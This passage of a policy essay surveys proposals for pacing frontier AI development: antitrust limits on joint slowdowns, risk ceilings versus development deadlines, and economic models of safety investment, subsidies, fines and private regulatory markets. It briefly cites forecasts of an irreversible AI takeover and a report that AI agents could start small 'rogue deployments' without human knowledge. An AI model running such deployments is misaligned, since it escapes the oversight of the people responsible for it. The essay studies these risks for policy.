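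Subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over public statements. In the class action, filed on September 18, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they argue reduces the value of their subscriptions. They say the coordination largely took place on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. The complaint doesn't prove that the companies made an agreement, but it shows that companies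 can face a lawsuit without having signed one.

### What legal protection could cover

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin. A waiver could help companies in the middle region learn what their rivals intend, but it would only let them talk about safety, not agree on a speed limit.

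Some members of Congress have tried to go further. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on one attempt in September. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) had argued for a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security risks.

The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but by October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", a term for keeping rivals out of a market (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls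 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Antitrust experts have been only a little more receptive. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel from across the political spectrum considered whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Most would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed plan.

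The two agencies opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026, so new guidance is possible. That guidance could clearly protect work such as sharing test methods or warning each other about attacks. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A joint slowdown is harder to protect because it could easily look like output restriction and the suppression of innovation. In a comment to the inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, welcomes collaboration on AI but lists both among the harms to watch for.

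Federal guidance also doesn't stop state attorneys general from suing, and customers can sue too, as the September suit shows. Felstead's legally cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model reaches specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would also bind companies that refuse to join a pact. In his November essay, Amodei proposed similar legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law is unlikely soon because Congress is deadlocked, which makes this the hardest kind of pause to obtain.

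### Whose profits would a slowdown protect?

Critics who speak of "moat-digging" suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to letting makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

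Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot rule out that companies would slow down together to raise profits, because its assumptions largely exclude that motive. In the model, development costs nothing and progress by both companies always makes both richer, so they would slow down together only to avoid a danger. Real development is extremely expensive. If companies spend much of that money taking customers from each other, agreeing to slow down could raise all their profits even if the technology were harmless.

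In the model, companies can also cooperate in ways that put profit ahead of safety. In part of the middle region, they can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. Each gets a period of rapid growth while the other holds back, and both accept the risk of disaster. An exemption that let companies coordinate their speeds without anyone checking the result could protect this arrangement as well as pacing.

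Amodei responded to the charge of self-interest in an August post archived by The Code. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He described the Pacing the Frontier letter as another such proposal. Anthropic's delay in November also suggests he was sincere, since a company that only wanted a cartel would have little reason to slow down before its rivals had agreed to.

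Exempting small companies answers only part of the objection. A developer just behind the leaders may be too large for the exemption and still have the most to lose from a common speed limit, which would keep it in second or third place. Under the model's pacing strategy, by contrast, the follower races until it catches up, and a leader that slows down gives up its lead. A real agreement that limited only the most capable models, and left everyone else free to reach that level, would restrict the leading company most and be much harder to describe as protection for incumbents.

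Karpf's objection applies even to such an agreement, because he also questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Companies that choose the threshold can set it where it suits them, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they chose it for safety or for profit. An evaluator who reports to the public could reveal how fast each company is moving, but someone would still have to decide what pace is unsafe.

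## Limiting risk or limiting delay

A government that wants to slow AI development has to decide how much to slow it. It could set a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe that a company may run each month, and let development take as long as that requires. To guard against losing the lead to a rival country, it could instead set a development deadline, which limits how late any new level of capability may arrive, and accept the risk that remains.

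Most of the numbers in this comparison come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published shortly after the employees' statement on pacing. It offers the US government four options:

- a temporary pause, in which companies use all their computing power (compute) to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers (for example, 70%) and for published safety research (25%)
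- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a risk ceiling, for example less than 1% existential risk per company per month

The group thinks the ceiling on risk would be best if the government could run it well, because companies could comply by making their methods safer or slowing down.

The 1% comes from an example in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group supposes that this would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling might reduce that chance to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Split among three leading companies, this works out to roughly 1% each per month. The group calls this enormously high, since US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic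 failure per flight hour. A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk. With three companies at 1% each, the combined risk reaches 40% in about 17 months and 60% in 30.

### Measuring risk and measuring delay

The AI Futures Project would enforce the ceiling by giving several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees and taking a weighted average of their risk estimates. It concedes that these estimates are subjective, that companies would press for lower ones, and that a government could use them against a company it disliked.

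So far, outside assessors have not produced such a number. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. A regulator couldn't check this verbal judgment against a 1% limit. Companies could also leave the exercise without any announcement.

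Capability is easier to test, but a deadline requires measuring delay, which is the gap between the date a model arrives and the date it would have arrived at full speed. Once a company slows down, nobody can observe the second date. The regulator also has to guess how much delay is acceptable. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because China learns so much from their models.

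### A model with both limits

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both limits at once without knowing how productive safety research is. In the model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period in the worked example. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the hazard rate is

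[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*, is the monthly danger of having a model of that capability in use. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the step and not on how long it takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure to the first danger, and it reduces overall risk only if safety research makes enough progress in those months. Raising *S* by ln 2 halves the hazard.

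Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgments, not data. To fit the 40% figure, Gan treats it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. This implies that a month of safety research, at its usual 5% of compute, removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 45% for customers.

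The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, so development may last 30 months instead of 18. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 per month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% per company. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 per month from its use alone, enough to cause a catastrophe every 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

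This fits into 30 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. At 57% of that productivity, the halvings would take the full 30 months with every chip used for safety research, leaving none for building the models. Below that level, no policy can keep both risk and delay within the promised limits.

### Learning first, then catching up

Under Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy, the company can keep both promises with productivity at 69% of the assumed value. It stops improving its models for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. After that year its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Every milestone arrives a year late, and the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the last one. Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would work if productivity is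 between 57% and 69% of the assumed value.

If safety research is as productive as assumed, the policy cuts the risk of catastrophe over the whole period from 75% at full speed to 2%. If it is 69% as productive, the risk under the policy is 8%. That 8% is usually compared with the 75%, but the two figures assume different levels of productivity.

The cost is 13% of the value of AI services over five years, even though customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is small because growing compute and better models make the later years worth much more. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two.

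It is hard to see who would fund this. In the model, compute keeps doubling whatever the company does, but a real company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to keep buying chips. Gan also finds a version that sacrifices less service, for a regulator who is sure that productivity will reach the full assumed level. The company learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its compute. This reduces services over five years by 4.1% and leaves a risk of 8%.

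Other assumptions change the answer more:

| Changed assumption | Effect on learn-then-replay |
|---|---|
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | Cost rises from 13% to 43% of five-year services |
| Half of safety knowledge stops working as models advance from the first milestone to the last | Required productivity rises from 69% to 107% of the assumed value |
| Full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, with the ceiling lowered to match | Required productivity stays at 69% |

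The second row is the most worrying. The policy works only if a year of research on comparatively weak models still protects people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't apply to the stronger models, the policy can no longer limit both risk and delay as promised, even at the productivity Gan assumes.

A regulator could also ask a company to do more safety work without delaying its models. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same scenario, a company moves compute from its customers to safety work and uses most of it early. Risk falls from 75% to 51%, every model arrives on time, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

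Whether the compute used to reduce risk should come from serving customers depends on how companies divide their compute. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% in the scenario. When that much compute goes to research, Gan finds that taking some from capability research reduces risk with less sacrifice than taking it from customers.

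### When safety research disappoints

If safety research turns out weaker than expected, a company under a risk ceiling has to slow down further, so the error appears as delay. If the rule instead fixes how companies divide their compute, models arrive on the same dates as before and the error appears as risk. Gan simulated both. Under the ceiling, the company slows just enough to comply and moves the compute it frees into safety research. Under the fixed shares, it gives 25% of its compute to safety and 7.7% to capability research. Full speed carries a 75% risk in every row:

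| Productivity of safety research | Delay under ceiling | Risk under ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Risk under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

Customers bear the cost of extra delay, along with a country that may lose its lead. Extra risk falls on everyone.

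With weak research, however, the ceiling produces both high risk and a long delay. At half the assumed research productivity, it leaves more risk than full speed does, because the company spends many more months just under the limit. This result is partly due to holding the full-speed risk at 75% in every row. If the models are equally dangerous in each case, weaker research also makes full speed riskier. At half productivity, the full-speed risk is then 94%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%, with a delay of 33 months.

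The ceiling does poorly even in the first row because this company slows down only when it reaches the limit, late in the period. By then, little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. A company that planned ahead could do better by adding safety compute early.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the ceiling cuts the risk by 65 percentage points, slightly more than the 63 points from fixed shares, which supports this view. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on how quickly safety research improves as models improve, which nobody has measured.

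### Three reasons to race

Either limit would be easier to enforce if companies had less to gain from speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) places three companies in the same scenario and separates their reasons for hurrying. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

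Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) before a company will accept it. For *N* companies, this hurdle is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month:

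| Reason to hurry | Size, % a month | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: money is worth more sooner | 0.25 | Nothing needs correcting |
| Harm borne by the other companies | 0.50 | A charge for the risk each company creates |
| The contest for the prize | 7.5 | A speed limit for all, or a smaller reward for being first |

Companies acting together would still discount the future, so their hurdle would be 0.25%. The harm in the second row arises because each of the three companies counts only a third of the damage its speed does to them all. The model leaves out people outside the industry, so a proper charge would be larger, and companies would have to pay it before any catastrophe.

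The contest needs a different remedy, which is to make a head start less valuable. If a head start improved a company's odds of winning by half as much, companies would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 8%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. Rules that make it easy for customers to switch providers might help, because a slower company could still win customers later.

Gan assumed that racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chose a strength for the contest that would explain that share. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how competitive the industry is. Anything else that makes companies hurry, such as overconfidence about safety, is counted as part of the contest.

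The contest's share of the total effect also depends on the order of the calculation. A common limit on research, chosen to maximize the companies' joint profits, would lengthen development from 18 to 69 months and cut the risk from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest alone would lower the risk to 12%, achieving 91% of that reduction. But if companies already count all the harm they do to each other, the risk starts at 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%.

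With a full-speed risk of 25%, the average falls to 44%, so harm to other companies becomes the larger part. If the risk is below about 12%, discounting and harm to other companies are enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest. In surveys of AI researchers, the median risk estimate is 5% to 10%. The researchers weren't asked about a full-speed race, which is presumably more dangerous, but executives who believe such numbers might race even if there were no prize for being first.

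A company that holds back alone reduces risk much less than a common limit would. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. More safety work without a speed limit is also less effective. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the companies move all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan concludes that September's White House accord will not slow the race.

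Companies would also slow down if all of them published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. But foreign rivals would get the findings too, and any delay in publishing would restore some of the competition.

A speed limit reduces risk much more when it also covers what companies do with the compute it frees. Suppose development takes 30 months and safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If companies cut capability research to 7.7% of compute and leave safety research at 5%, the risk is 47%. Raising safety research to 25% lowers the risk to 16%, and learn-then-replay, which gives customers nothing until the end, lowers it to 2%.

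## Subsidies, fines and audits in the AI supply chain

Many people use AI through products that other firms build on a developer's model. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the customer blames the agency, not the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety such a market produces by itself, and what audits, fines and subsidies would change.

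### One provider and ten firms

In Tsoy's model, a single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and demand sets the prices.

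Everyone maximizes profit and anticipates the later stages. Accidents cost the firms money, through penalties or a damaged reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

A firm's cost per customer is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the firm's own, both measured by the amount of data. Perfect training would bring the cost down to *a*. The accident cost that training can reduce is *b*, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because a provider's general data helps a firm less than data from its own business. Tsoy bases the formula on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data.

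Suppose there are ten firms with 3.25 million customers each and fairly similar products. Let *b* be 10 cents, β be 1 and ρ be ½, and let a unit of safety data cost anyone $1,000. The model starts with *n* = 1, so accidents cost 10 cents per customer without further training. The safety level is *k* + √*n*. Accidents cost 1 cent per customer at a safety level of 10, and half a cent at 20.

### Why the firms invest more than the provider

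If one firm's cost rises by a cent per customer, its profit falls by $40,000. Its nine rivals take some of its business and gain $30,000 in total, so the industry loses only $10,000. Preventing accidents is therefore worth four times as much to a firm as to the industry.

This is why competing firms invest more than is good for their joint profits. Raising the safety level from 10 to 20 costs a firm $10,000 and brings it $20,000, so each firm does it. But $15,000 of that gain comes from rivals, and once all ten firms have done it, each is $5,000 worse off than if they had all stopped at 10. Counting the benefit to customers from lower prices, the best level is about 19, close to what competition produces in this example. With only five such firms, each would invest less than is best for firms and customers together.

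An earlier review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was more pessimistic about competition. It warned that firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs tend to underinvest in safety, but noted a lack of direct studies of the AI market. Its warning concerned the market for general-purpose models, whereas Tsoy's competitors are the customers of such a model and pay for their own accidents.

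The provider has the opposite problem because its training helps all ten firms, but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The combined profits of the firms and the provider would be highest if it bought 25 units of training. If it has the same bargaining power as the firms and charges a flat subscription, it buys 6.25 units. If it charges by use, it buys only about 4, because every dollar it collects that way costs a firm $1.23 in profit. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has invested.

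In this example, the provider's low investment wastes money without making the products less safe. The firms want a safety level of 20 whatever the provider does, so they buy 17.5 units each instead of the 15 they would need if the provider bought 25. More competition does not always help. If 100 firms shared the same market, each would be too small to pay for its own training, so the provider would do all of it and the safety level would be about 11.

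### Who pays for each measure

To compare the measures, suppose also that a perfectly trained model would save a firm 2 cents per customer after the cost of running it. Tsoy's formulas then give these changes in profits and public money, in thousands of dollars:

| Measure | Safety level | Ten firms together | Provider | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | – | – |
| Provider must buy 25 units of training | 20 | +13 | −6 | 0 |
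| Firms must reach a safety level of 30 | 30 | −67 | −17 | 0 |
| Fines double the cost of accidents | 28 | −21 | −83 | +115 |
| Government pays half of the firms' training costs | 28 | +5 | +54 | −135 |
| Government pays half of the provider's training costs | 20 | +13 | +6 | −12 |

The table leaves out the cost of inspections, which Tsoy assumes the regulator pays. It also leaves out fines for accidents that no amount of training could prevent.

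In this example, auditing the provider is cheap and raises total profits, but it doesn't make the final products safer, because the firms cut their own training by as much as the provider's training helps them. The provider would have to buy more than 400 units of training to push the safety level above 20, but it would start losing money at about 285 and leave the market. General training transfers poorly here. If it transferred better, or if the firms did no training of their own, an audit could improve safety more.

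A minimum standard for the firms raises safety once it exceeds the level they would choose anyway, but if it is too strict, they stop using AI. In the example, this happens at a level of about 76, where the model no longer saves enough to cover its costs.

Fines that double the cost of accidents have the same effect on safety as a subsidy that covers half the cost of the firms' training, but fines take money from the firms while a subsidy gives them money. Fines make the model less valuable to the firms, who then negotiate lower fees, so the provider bears much of the burden even though it never pays a fine. Fines could also slow adoption. A subsidy makes the model more valuable, and the provider captures most of the added profit through higher fees. The provider also cuts its own training from 6.25 units to 1.6, because that training now saves the firms less money.

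Subsidizing the provider costs far less but, like the audit, leaves the final safety level at 20. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover some of this subsidy by taxing the companies, whose total profits rise by more than the subsidy costs.

If a regulator merely shifts existing legal liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody invests more. Liability that adds to the total cost of accidents does increase training, as long as training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added cost mainly shrinks the market and leaves less money for safety.

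All these results assume perfect enforcement. In the example, a firm that must reach a level of 30 gains about $3,300 by secretly staying at 20. If audits catch one such firm in ten, the fine has to exceed about $33,000 to deter cheating.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice. Unlike catastrophes, these errors happen often enough for a firm to learn what they cost. Even with smaller errors, the firms ignore harm to others, so they could invest more than is best for their profits and still not invest enough for everyone else.

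Tsoy also assumes that the firms are all alike and that AI changes their costs too little to drive any of them out of business, which limits the markets the model fits. A technology that lets one firm take over its industry would create different incentives.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule that is too weak has no effect in Tsoy's model, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a rule can do harm. Their basic model has one provider and one firm that adapts the provider's AI model, and a safer product earns more revenue. In their simplest example, revenue equals the product's safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

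Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.50 and each company earns about 0.19. If a regulator then requires the firm's product to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. The provider can stop investing because the firm must now reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The firm stays, with a profit of 0.005, while the provider's profit rises to 0.245.

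A weaker rule can do more damage. With a minimum of 0.38, the provider still stops investing, and safety falls by 24%. The provider goes back to its original investment only if the minimum is below 0.375, because the product would earn too little without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the firm alone will backfire in this kind of market however the two companies split the revenue, unless one of them takes it all.

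The two papers differ mainly because their firms respond differently when the provider invests less. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so a provider that cuts its investment ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. This gives the provider a reason to invest, which the rule removes by forcing the firm to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a fixed total, so they already make up the shortfall without a rule, and a minimum below that total gives the provider no new opportunity to invest less.

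These responses follow from the costs and benefits each model assumes. In Laufer and colleagues' model, every gain in safety is worth the same, but it costs a company more the more safety the company has already added. In Tsoy's model, every unit of data costs the same, but it is worth less the safer the product already is. Tsoy also attributes the backfiring to the lack of competition between firms in the earlier model. Competition seems less important, since each firm's target in Tsoy's model doesn't depend on how much its rivals invest.

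Tsoy's assumptions fit a firm that improves safety by collecting more examples of the same kind, while Laufer and colleagues' assumptions fit a firm that runs out of easy fixes. A regulator may not know which kind of firm it faces or how safe the product would be without a rule, so it may not be able to tell whether a proposed minimum is weak.

Rules for both companies avoid the problem. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies couldn't achieve this with a promise alone, because once the provider had invested, the firm would earn more by adding less than it had agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

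### Cheaper computing power in a race

Governments can also subsidize compute, but developers can use it for capability as well as safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study how the price of compute affects safety in a race between developers. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

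Performance is *p* = *BX_p*^β, where *X_p* is the compute spent on it. Safety is

*s* = *AX_s*^α/*p*^θ,

where *X_s* is the compute spent on safety and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. (The other Greek letters are also separate from those in Tsoy's formula.)

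Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles its spending of compute on both. Safety work multiplies *s* by 2^α, but better performance divides it by 2^(θβ). The developer becomes safer only if α is greater than θβ. With α and β both at ½ and an initial 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the results are:

| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% higher | 91% |
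| 1 | None | 90% |
| 2 | 29% lower | 86% |

Developers may also change how they divide their compute. In the cases that Jensen and colleagues solved by computer, the same condition still held for identical developers. Cheaper compute raises safety if θ is below α/β. If θ is above α/β, cheaper compute lowers safety, and a tax on compute would make the race safer.

Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ for real models. They mention one study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests that cheap compute isn't necessarily dangerous. But that study dates from 2022, and its models could not carry out cyberattacks on their own.

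A government subsidy for only the more careful developer can backfire. The rival falls behind and cuts its safety work to keep up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to compensate. Subsidizing the less careful developer can work better. It gains a lead and can do more safety work, while its careful rival is less willing to cut corners in response.

The result depends on how much the two developers differ, what makes one more careful, and who can cause a disaster. Subsidizing the careful developer is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer is extremely overconfident about how easy safety is. It may not be if the difference is modest or if losers can cause disasters too. In many cases where the two differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the one that worries less does more good.

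A very large subsidy for one developer avoids this problem. If its compute is nearly free, rivals can no longer compete, and the developer can use its resources for safety. In the model, the risk of disaster then approaches zero. But the prize in the model is the same size no matter how capable the winner's AI is. A real company might keep pushing for better performance even without rivals. The government would also have chosen the winner of the race.

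Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their warning is still useful for policy because a modest subsidy to a slightly more careful company is the kind most likely to backfire, and it is politically easier than a huge subsidy.

### Public money in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the main plans to pay companies for safety work have so far remained proposals. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit for AI security research and responsible development in its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). In the example of the ten firms, a 25% cut in training costs would raise the safety level from 20 to 23.

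The spending condition is meant to keep taxpayers from funding work that companies would do anyway. It would do little to prevent this in an industry where budgets grow every year, because a company could qualify without changing its plans. Companies might also relabel ordinary compliance work as safety research, since the eight qualifying research areas include data privacy and AI governance.

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose combining a research credit with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also penalize unsafe developers by taking back their tax benefits, and use the money for public safety projects. This would require someone to decide which developers are unsafe.

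Prizes are another option. A bill before the U.S. Senate since February 2026 would offer prizes for "Grand Challenges" in AI. The program would end after five years, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill supports AI research and innovation in general, so the prizes might not reward safety.

Britain already subsidises AI alignment research. The Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute leads, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It has also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that use AI, as it announced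 in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

The first alignment grants were announced only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the research has made any model safer. At the time, the UK government promised a second round for that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). According to the project's website, a similar program is now unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

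In October, Britain announced a much larger package of about £600 million, mostly for defenses against health and security threats from AI. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported that the biggest share would go to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release, will get another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

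Very little of this money pays a developer to take precautions, so it barely changes what a company gains by skipping them. It could still help indirectly, because published research can make precautions cheaper for every developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes it easier for rivals to slow down together.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, has pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years to British safety researchers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that the pledge includes no cash. The recipients include Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, but Nvidia had not said how it would divide the capacity among laboratories when Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) appeared. Universities aren't competing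 to build the most capable model, so giving them compute is less likely to provoke the reaction from rivals that Jensen and colleagues describe.

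## Private regulators paid to verify safety

A government that wants to check frontier models may struggle to hire people who can test them. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private companies to do the checking. Under their proposal, called a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each developer must then buy oversight from one of them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) used commercial drones as its example. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) applies the idea to frontier models.

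In one example, a government wants to keep terrorists from using AI models to make biological weapons. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to test its safeguards. An expert panel grants a license only if the company's tests justify "high confidence" that attackers can't get help from the model in making these weapons. The panel keeps reviewing the tests and may replace this general principle with specific measures as it learns more.

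### What developers would shop for

Developers could switch regulators and would compare them on cost and efficiency. Regulators aren't supposed to differ on safety, because one that misses the government's target can lose its license. Each regulator can therefore earn more by finding a cheaper or faster way to reach that target. Private regulators can also raise money from investors, who can back several testing methods at once and absorb the losses from those that fail. Hadfield and Clark think public agencies are bad at taking such risks.

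A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries. A developer could then sell in all of them after one set of tests, while each country kept its own standard.

If the government can't tell careful private regulators from careless ones, developers will prefer the careless ones, which cost less and cause less trouble. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares private AI regulators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, which put the agencies under pressure to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark blame the government for failing to supervise the agencies, which were also legally protected from liability for their mistakes.

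### How good testing changes the race

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask in *Both Eyes Open* how a government should pay private regulators when it can't tell which ones are good. They add 50 regulators and 50 AI companies to the race model of Han and colleagues. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a weak one never does. A company that gets caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

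Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only under a good regulator. With a speed advantage of 1.5, a setback risk of 0.6 and a prize worth 100 per round, they earn the following per round:

| | Weak regulator, rival safe | Weak regulator, rival unsafe | Good regulator, rival safe | Good regulator, rival unsafe |
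|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe company** | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| **Unsafe company** | 60 | 30 | 44 | 19 |

(These figures leave out income from early products. They also include the speed advantage in one entry where the paper's payoff table omits it, apparently by mistake.)

Whether its rival is safe or unsafe, a company earns more by being unsafe under a weak regulator and by being safe under a good one. With good testing, imitation leads companies to be safe when the risk is above about 0.37, rather than 0.78. The lower threshold is close to 0.33, the level above which companies as a group do better by being safe.

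### Bounties and vigilant payments

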